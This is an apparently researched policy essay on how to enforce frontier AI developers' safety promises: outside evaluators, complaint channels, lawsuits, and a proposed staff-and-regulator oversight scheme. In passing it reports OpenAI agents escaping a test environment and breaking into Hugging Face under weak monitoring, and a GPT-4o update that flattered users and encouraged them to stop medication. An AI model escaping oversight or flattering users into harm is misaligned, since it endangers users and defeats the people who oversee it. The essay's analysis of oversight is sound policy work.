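METR has so far kept its access despite criticizing Anthropic. In May it called the February report inadequate, and by August it had staff inside the company. But in every 2026 review of a Risk Report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would still invite METR in if METR found a model too dangerous to release, or whether METR would hesitate to make such a finding. An evaluator that wants access next year has a reason to be gentle this year, even if it takes no money. Ayres and Braithwaite described this kind of capture in regulators.

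It would help if someone other than management chose the evaluator. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

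If METR had published exactly how Anthropic doubled its rate of progress, competitors could have copied the method, and the dangers METR was assessing might have arrived sooner. Withholding such details can therefore serve safety, but it also protects Anthropic's profits, and a reader can't tell which motive explains each redaction.

Evaluators can also leak information or make mistakes. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. The four incidents at Anthropic all happened in tests built by one outside partner, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. Developers therefore have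 good reason to be careful about which evaluators they let in and what those evaluators take away.

None of this justifies withholding the evidence from a government that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Officials could then check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without showing it to a competitor. They would need technical help to understand it, which METR says it already gives the European Union's AI Office.

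## Complaints from users and others affected by AI

Unlike METR, affected users don't need a developer's permission to find problems with its models. They may be the first outsiders to notice that an AI system has done harm, but they are much less likely to notice a broken safety commitment that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

### What affected users can detect

The attack on Hugging Face is an example of both. Hugging Face was not a customer using OpenAI's agents, yet it noticed their break-in before OpenAI did. But it could not have known about the poor monitoring that two OpenAI employees had warned of. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, the monitoring would have been just as poor, and nobody outside OpenAI would have had anything to report.

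Most people also have much less evidence than a technology company with its own security staff. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can at least show the conversation to a regulator. But a job applicant rejected by a screening tool sees only the rejection, which looks the same whether the tool was biased, the employer was biased or another candidate was better.

Some people are excluded without ever seeing a rejection. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a 2018 complaint in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that Facebook let employers show adverts for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. The ACLU's lawyer had trouble finding women to bring the case because, she explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

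### Where a complaint can go

| Recipient | Who can complain | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| National AI authority in the EU | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | Take the complaint into account and follow its own procedure |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Any member of the public, about a critical safety incident | Nothing; it "may" review the report |
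| New York City's consumer agency | Consumers and workers | Decide whether to investigate; it can demand documents and sue |
| A court | Someone with a legal claim, usually for an injury | Rule on the claim, if the parties don't settle |

The EU has the broadest rule on who can complain. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain, including one that hasn't used the system or suffered any harm. But it doesn't require the authority to investigate or to reach a decision by a deadline.

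Article 85 is also mainly useful for complaints about finished products, such as a hiring tool. The duties closest to a frontier safety policy apply to the general-purpose models on which such products are built, and the EU's AI Office supervises those models. Under Article 89, companies that build their own products on these models have a right to complain to the office about them. An ordinary person can write to the office but has no right to have it consider the letter.

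On 27 July 2026, the EU amended the act and changed how the two kinds of supervisor divide their responsibilities. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office alone now oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. ChatGPT seems to be one of these systems, so a complaint about it would go to the AI Office. A complaint about another company's product built on the same model would usually go to a national authority. People who complain will often not know which model a product uses.

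A complaint that persuades the EU to act can have serious consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

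Some Europeans had nowhere to complain at first. On 6 August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* says that transparency rules, such as those for AI that interacts directly with people, have applied since that date. But the duties for many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, have been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A European can therefore complain today about a chatbot that pretends to be human, but an applicant rejected by an untested hiring tool will usually have to rely on older discrimination laws.

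California's reporting route is in force but requires information that most people don't have. Under SB 53, a report to the Office of Emergency Services must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Someone who has been hurt can supply the date and description. To explain why the event counts, they must understand a narrow legal definition, and only an insider is likely to know whether it involved internal use.

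Outsiders will also find it hard to learn how many people report incidents this way. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, but only for incidents it has reviewed. Since it doesn't have to review what the public sends, a total of zero could mean either that it received no reports or that it reviewed none of them.

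Bommasani and colleagues recommended a reporting system partly because even perfect safety policies can't prevent every harm, and because existing regulators might already have the power to deal with the problems it uncovered. The system would work best if the office accepted reports of smaller harms and passed them to whichever agency could act. SB 53 lets the office pass on reports of critical safety incidents, but people with lesser complaints have to find the right agency themselves.

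Complaints could go to a consumer agency. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can demand documents from companies and sue them for deceptive practices, seeking refunds, penalties and court orders, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A false safety claim in a chatbot advert could in principle count as deceptive. The agency can't yet challenge a practice that is unconscionable (grossly unfair) but not deceptive without first completing a long rulemaking process. A bill introduced on 12 November 2026 would let it act faster.

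### A hiring law that depended on complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has already tried to enforce an AI law mainly through complaints. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers must give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using an automated tool to assess them. They must also have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. Like a frontier safety policy, the law requires companies to test an AI system and tell the public about it, although it doesn't address catastrophic risk.

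Sources disagree on whether DCWP had to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, says the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely used it, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

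The agency attributed this to a shortage of resources. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Waiting for complaints takes few resources, because an agency that receives none has nothing to investigate.

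Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that no complaints had been made by September 2024. The Comptroller counted only two in the two-year period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

New Yorkers do complain to this agency about other things. In 2024 it received 436 complaints about sick leave and 206 about the city's law on predictable work schedules, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024* (2025) and *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025), respectively. More people may have trouble with sick leave than with hiring tools, so the number of complaints would probably differ even if both laws worked well. But applicants usually don't know that software made the decision, whereas workers know when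 their boss refuses to pay for a sick day.

Employers were supposed to solve this problem by notifying candidates. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used these tools, and others may have emailed the notices or put them where the students couldn't find them.

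Employers also had a lot of freedom to decide that the law didn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two companies buy the same software, and one ranks applicants mainly by the software's score while the other treats the score as one of several equal factors. Only the first needs an audit, and applicants to either company can't see how much the score counted. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this situation, in which outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

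### What the auditors found when they looked

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's general helpline, 311, and posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The city also failed to record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so the count of two may be too low.

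In the earlier detection formula, losing three-quarters of reports before anyone reads them would reduce the chance of catching a breach from 13.7% to about 7%. Giving the helpline's staff better instructions would fix this at very little cost.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. DCWP had hardly used its formal investigation procedures or the technical experts in another city department.

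These are only potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. But the sample probably makes compliance look better than it was, because all 32 companies had at least published something. It didn't include employers that ignored the law completely, and an inspector can't find those employers by reading published audits.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it had received only two complaints and checked only companies that published audits, so it was unlikely to see such evidence even if violations were widespread. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and more use of technical experts. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors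 had identified.

WilmerHale reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff, a new research division, and a strong interest in algorithmic decisions. A council bill from May 2026 would create an office within DCWP to receive complaints about AI, with an online portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. A portal would prevent complaints from getting lost, but it wouldn't help people who don't know they have something to complain about.

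### When people know what happened to them

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, deals better with that problem. When a platform removes a user's post or suspends an account, it must give the user its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The user can complain to the platform for free and then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

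The European Commission says that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and decided against the platform in about half of the cases they closed. People are more likely to pursue a case they expect to win, so that share doesn't measure how often platforms make mistakes. But the number of disputes suggests that many users will complain when a company has to tell them what it decided and where they can appeal.

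The same law lets regulators certify organisations with special expertise as trusted flaggers. Platforms must prioritise their reports of illegal content. Trusted flaggers can therefore sort complaints, as the Workers Defense Project did for OSHA in Austin.

An AI developer could notify users when it closes their account or when an AI system makes a decision about them. A similar notice for a skipped safety test would be harder to design, because skipping the test may affect everyone slightly and no particular person has a decision to appeal. The nearest equivalent would be for the developer to state publicly, at each release, which promised tests it had completed.

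### Suing instead of complaining

Regulators can ignore complaints, but a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit risks losing it. American courts can also order the company to hand over internal documents, so an affected user might learn that it skipped a test.

Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue. Bills in the New York State legislature would let them sue employers as well as the developers and vendors of hiring tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. The right to sue developers and vendors matters because a city employer that rents a tool may know little about how it works. Some applicants are already suing vendors under other laws. Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* on a man who says that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. He had no choice about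 using the software because the employers had chosen it.

In chatbot cases, the evidence of harm is easier to find. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She had his conversations with the chatbot. A year later, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle. Garcia's lawsuit probably contributed to the change, but it is hard to say how much, because other families were also suing, regulators were pressing the company, and the parties did not announce the terms of the settlement.

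The ACLU's complaint against Facebook had a clearer effect. In March 2019, Facebook settled with the ACLU and several other groups that had brought similar cases, and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting adverts for jobs, housing or credit by age, gender or postcode. These terms were public and applied to every advertiser, so they protected people who had never heard of the case.

### Costs, delays and weak claims

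Few people can afford to sue alone. Suppose, for illustration, a biased tool costs an applicant $20,000 in lost pay, the chance of winning is 10%, and the case would cost $200,000 to bring. The applicant could expect to recover $2,000 on average, so no sensible lawyer would take the case for a share of the winnings. If 1,000 applicants with the same loss sued together, they could expect to recover $2 million, and the case would be worth bringing even if it cost several times as much as an individual one. A private right to sue may therefore be of little use without group claims.

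Lawsuits are also slow. Garcia's took more than a year to settle, and developers now release several new models in that time. A judgment about an old model may still establish what a company must do in future, but it can't prevent a dangerous release next month.

More fundamentally, people usually can't sue until they have been injured. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons and nothing happens, no user has lost anything. If something does happen, the damage could be far greater than the company can pay. Lawsuits therefore put more pressure on developers to avoid common harms, such as bad advice or discrimination, than to avoid rare disasters.

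The threat of lawsuits can make companies less open. *Null Compliance* calculates that an employer that never publishes a bias audit could be fined at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that publishes an audit suggesting discrimination may lose far more in court. Nearly all the audits the study found reported good results, with the less successful group at least 80% as likely to be selected as the most successful one. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them secret or decided that the law didn't apply.

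This is a problem for AI safety too, because a developer that publishes a worrying test result gives future claimants evidence. Lawmakers could discourage developers from hiding required results by making the penalty for doing so higher than the likely cost of publishing them. They could also limit liability for honest disclosure, but that would protect developers at the expense of people they had harmed.

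Some claims will be weak, particularly when an applicant can only guess why a tool rejected them. Even companies that kept their promises may pay to settle these claims to avoid legal costs. Courts can dismiss the weakest claims early, but if they demand detailed evidence at the start, they will also dismiss good claims by people who need the company's documents to prove them.

### People who never used the system

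People who never used an AI system may have the most to lose from it and still find it hardest to complain. A victim of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI, and has no account with the developer and no record of the attacker's conversation with the system. Non-users do have one advantage over users, who may have accepted terms that limit claims or send disputes to private arbitration.

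Organisations can notice patterns that no individual can see, for example by collecting hundreds of similar complaints or testing a product themselves. They can also bring a claim for a whole group. In the EU, qualified consumer organisations can do this over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. Group claims spare each person the cost of a lawsuit, though someone still has to fund the organisation and decide which cases it takes.

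Outside groups had already done some of this work in New York. DCWP took the 32 companies it reviewed from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU, which gave the agency far more leads than the public did. The agency then missed most of the potential violations. The groups could not correct this because Local Law 144 gave them no role in the agency's review and no right to sue.

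## A combined enforcement scheme and the objections to it

New York City's hiring law gave people a way to complain about AI, but hardly anyone used it, and the city declined to find out why. Involving workers has gone better elsewhere, and the evidence from those places suggests five conditions that help.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold at AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector who must respond | Sweden's regulator normally visits the same or next day if an employer disputes a stoppage | No. California's attorney general doesn't have to investigate a report |
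| Retaliation that costs the employer a lot | Injuries fell after American courts let fired workers win punitive damages | Partly. Safety staff in California can sue, but contractors are mostly unprotected |
| Representatives whom managers don't choose | Newly certified American unions brought more inspections and took part in them | Hardly. Staff at Google DeepMind are trying to form a union |
| Capable managers | Bangladeshi safety committees improved most in better-managed factories | Uncertain |
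| Harm that people can see | Workers could point to unguarded machines and count unpaid hours | Rarely. A skipped test hurts nobody at first |

The evidence is best for making retaliation costly, which Johnson, Schwab and Koval studied across many states and years. It is weaker for having capable managers, because Boudreau's results on safety were uncertain. AI developers employ very able people, but OpenAI's executives reportedly prioritized the release schedule over two employees' warnings about monitoring.

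Independent representation may soon get its first real test. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to allow a ballot at Google DeepMind. It says about 1,000 staff are eligible, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives the number as 1,200. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. The organisers mainly object to military uses of the company's technology and want a right to refuse certain projects, but a recognised union could also ask for seats on a safety committee. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, consists of company leaders. OpenAI's policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, lets the company's leadership reject the group's advice, under the oversight of a board committee.

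Unlike a factory worker, an AI engineer who reports a skipped test also mostly protects strangers, so silence is more tempting. But there are far fewer frontier developers than factories to inspect. Fine and Round (2021), in *Proposed actions to using existing statutory authority*, note that the International Labour Organization recommends one inspector for every 10,000 workers. By that standard, the United States would need 16,500, far more than its main federal labour agencies employed. An AI regulator with 36 staff, the size of the EU's model evaluation unit last summer, could assign six to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord.

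### A register of promises and five ways to check it

People can't report a broken promise if they don't know what the company promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning broad commitments into controls, specific actions that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. For example, a company might promise that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, will stay accurate after release. The controls could include naming two people to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting after every release.

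The scheme described here would list these controls in a register that all staff can read, showing when each test is due and whether it has been done. If a promise was too vague to turn into a control, the register would list it as impossible to check. The scheme's five parts come mostly from existing proposals, but their combination, the register, the deadlines and the size of the fine were invented for this scheme.

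The first is a safety committee on which elected staff hold half the seats, a model borrowed from ordinary workplaces. Elected members could question managers about missing entries in the register and complain to a regulator on a colleague's behalf, but they could not block a release.

The second is private interviews between employees and an outside auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that such interviews can reveal a culture of cutting corners. The difficulty is hiding who said what. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worked on a harder version of this problem, in which a government might watch its AI workers and block their messages to foreign inspectors. They suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office the inspectors control. If every visit is the same length, managers can't tell who had something to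 report.

Baker and colleagues would also let employees check the company's declarations about their own work. This is useful because employees may see something wrong without realising it. If the company declares that staff first used a model on 20 March, an engineer who used it on 1 March can contradict the declaration without knowing which test was due between those dates.

Third, a regulator would have to look into each complaint. LawAI recommends a formal reporting office, and Beri and Baker would have such an office advise people who aren't sure they have reasonable grounds. The scheme adds a requirement that the regulator request the relevant records within two working days and tell the complainant the outcome within 30 days. It wouldn't require a site visit, because OSHA built up an overwhelming backlog when it tried to inspect after virtually every complaint.

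The regulator should also keep the committee's elected members informed, as Fine and Round recommend for worker organisations. The manager members should not get these updates, since they might work out who complained.

Fourth, contractors, outside evaluators and independent researchers could report to the same office under a safe harbour. LawAI prioritises protecting their confidential reports because testers are well placed to discover new risks. The scheme would also require a developer that ended a tester's contract within a year of a report to prove it had another reason.

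The last part of the scheme pools user reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. People report specific experiences with an AI system, an administrator looks for patterns among the reports, and certain patterns trigger action. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way. If people report heart inflammation unusually often after one vaccine, officials investigate that vaccine.

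ChatGPT users did something similar informally in April 2025. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, people complained online that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. They add that a problem that harmed only a few users could easily go unnoticed on social media.

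Suppose an administrator normally receives 20 reports a week about a chatbot's medical advice. If people report independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a jump to 45 after an update is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Dai and colleagues' ChatGPT example, OpenAI collects the reports. The scheme would instead use an outside administrator, which would have to notify the regulator of any such jump.

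### One breach, with and without a regulator

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff use it for ordinary work, then gives 300 engineers a new model without running the test. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that governance proposals have often overlooked this kind of internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that, by default, auditors may not know about it.

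| Day | With a regulator | With no regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 engineers start using the untested model | The same |
| 3 | One sees no test result in the register and tells an elected committee member | The same, if the company keeps a register |
| 4 | The committee asks the responsible manager for the result | The same |
| 6 | The manager has none, so the committee complains to the regulator | The committee complains to the board or the outside auditor |
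| 8 | The regulator orders the company to preserve and hand over its records | Nobody can demand the records |
| 15 | Inspectors compare the dates and interview staff | The auditor asks questions, if its contract allows |
| 20 | The regulator bans ordinary use until the company completes the test | Managers decide whether to stop using the model |
| 36 | The regulator fines the company, publishes its finding and tells the complainant | No fine; the company decides what to publish |

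The register matters most on day 3. Without a shared record, the engineers using the model may not know that a test is missing, and the testers who haven't run the test may not know that anyone is using the model, so both groups could miss the breach.

To prove it, inspectors mainly need three dates. The access log shows when ordinary use began, the test record shows when the test took place, and an approval message shows which manager allowed the use and when. If the company says the 300 engineers were all testing the model, interviews can establish what they were doing. The company's records of computing power can also show whether the model was running. Federal reviews could make some of this evidence easier to get. Fortune cites a report that the government's 30-day review of new models would involve detailed access logs and limit employees' use of the models.

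To deter a breach, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed what the company gains. Suppose that three weeks of early use are worth $30 million and that the company has a 37% chance of getting caught. That chance comes from the earlier detection example, in the case where insiders reported twice as often and the regulator confirmed every report. The fine would need to exceed about $81 million. California's maximum of $1 million would be too small to deter the company on its own, but the EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be high enough for any developer with turnover above $2.7 billion. If the breach carried a single fixed fine, a whistleblower who receives a percentage of it would also have no reason to delay reporting in the hope that the fine would grow.

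Without a regulator, people can still notice the breach and ask about it. If a manager has forgotten the test, asking may be enough. The later steps fail when managers know about the breach and want to continue. The two employees who warned OpenAI about its monitoring got about as far as day 4.

The White House accord provides a board committee and an outside auditor but leaves most of the right-hand column unchanged. The companies must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, as Stan reports, but the auditors have no deadline. An auditor could hear about the untested model in January and not report on it until the summer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* also lists saying nothing publicly as one of a company's options after a review, and warns that auditors may be lenient to keep a large client.

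Employees could go to the press instead, at some risk. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's London staff are already frustrated by legally binding limits on what they may say. A contract like the Bangladesh Accord would be a better substitute for a regulator. Under it, developers could agree in advance to let an arbitrator see their logs, restrict a model and order a payment. This would restore the missing steps, but only at companies that signed.

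### Objections with a workable reply

**Leaks.** Every extra person who sees a developer's records could leak a trade secret or a method for making a weapon. For a missing test, though, inspectors mainly need dates. Baker and colleagues also describe a way for employees to check confidential declarations without showing them to an inspector:

1. The company loads its declarations onto a computer.
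2. An employee reads those about their own work. A company representative and an inspector supervise, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The employee tells the inspector whether the declarations are accurate.

The inspector never sees the secrets, and the company can't see which declarations the employee looked at. The two sides can also agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask, so staff can tell the company if an inspector presses them for anything else. When inspectors need to read documents, the company can keep them in a secure room and record every file the inspectors open.

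LawAI suggests that developers would worry less about their secrets if the law protected only reports to a secure government office. That would be reasonable if the office had to respond, but if it could ignore reports, employees would have no other protected way to raise their concerns. The reply to the objection about secrets is also weaker when the company ran the test badly, because someone then has to read the test itself. A few inspectors will therefore need both technical skill and security clearance.

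**False and tactical complaints.** Inspectors can quickly reject a false claim that a test is missing, because the records will show that the test took place. If a regulator received 200 complaints a year and each took two days to check, two inspectors could handle them all. Complaints about whether a test was good enough would take much longer, and the regulator would need to sort them by seriousness.

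A staff group might still file 50 complaints just before a launch to gain leverage in a pay dispute. This would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't stop the launch, because the regulator would restrict a model only after finding a breach, and the company could carry on while inspectors checked its records. Campaigners could also flood the system for user reports, so its administrator should ask for the conversation behind each report and treat a sudden rise as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

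**Experts know better.** Auditors and safety experts are better judges of danger than most employees, and far better than most users. The scheme therefore leaves the judgement to them and uses everyone else to find problems. Experts need this help because an auditor can assess a company's main product correctly and still miss a riskier internal model. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that the settings an auditor tested may differ from those in use. In December 2025, it found that most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users had and made one-off assessments. METR has since had much better access at Anthropic, but that access still depends on the company's permission.

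The experts also have gaps in their knowledge. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* compares six kinds of firm that could review a developer. Large accounting firms know how to check compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, and the reverse is true of organisations such as METR. A joint team could cover both, though it would cost more and might make it less clear who was responsible for a mistake. Employees would still know things that neither kind of expert did, such as which model they had used that morning.

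### Objections that remain unanswered

**Employees own shares,** so a scandal that delays a release can cost the whole staff money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and suggests that a rise in an AI company's value could act as the same kind of shared reward. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which Duball mentions, could make its employees more aware of the share price.

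Suppose an employee owns $2 million of the company's shares and a proven breach would cut the share price by 5%. Reporting the breach would cost the employee $100,000, which a regulator could repay with a reward. But if 1,000 colleagues each owned the same amount, they would lose $100 million in total, and no plausible reward would compensate them all. The employee would have to keep working with them. Companies could pay bonuses for compliance, but these would be small compared with such large shareholdings.

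Owning shares doesn't keep every employee quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, and employees who expect to hold their shares for years have a reason to prevent a disaster that would make those shares worthless. The scheme can rely on some such employees, but it has no good way to ensure that one of them sees the breach.

**Small teams.** Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But perhaps only five people know that a particular test was faulty. If one of them complains, equal-length visits won't hide which team the information came from.

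Programmed inspections could help conceal that someone had complained. If a regulator checked six companies' records every month and complaints prompted another eight checks a year, only one check in ten would result from a complaint. A manager unaware of any breach would have little reason to suspect anyone if the regulator always asked for the same records. A manager who knew about a breach would be more suspicious, since a breach makes a complaint more likely.

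The law can help too. Fine and Round explain that American courts let the government withhold the names of workers who report wage violations, even after sharing them with a partner organisation. But judges can order disclosure if the employer needs a name to defend itself, and colleagues may still guess who made the report. AI is a tight-knit industry, and in 47 to 77% of Beri and Baker's cases the whistleblower had to overcome a fear of social consequences.

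Teams may also get smaller as AI takes over more of the work, leaving fewer people who could report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train the AI systems doing this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A dishonest company could remove this training, although the people who removed it would then be witnesses. Nobody has shown that an AI system would reliably report its developer, so the scheme could lose its best source of information as models become more dangerous.

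**Rare catastrophes.** A factory inspector can eventually compare injuries before and after a new rule, but an AI regulator may have no catastrophes to count. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and the scheme halves it. The chance of going ten years without one would be about 90% without the scheme and 95% with it, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the scheme had worked.

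A regulator could at least measure whether people notice missing tests. It could arrange drills with a company's board, in which a manager deliberately leaves a promised test out of the register to see whether anyone complains. If staff reported 12 of 20 such gaps, the true detection rate would probably be between 36% and 81%. Staff would have to know that drills sometimes happened, which might make them more alert than usual or more likely to dismiss a real gap as another drill.

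Even a perfect score in these drills would not show that the promised tests can detect a catastrophic danger. A developer could run every test on time, and employees could confirm this, but the model could still have a dangerous ability that none of the tests measured.
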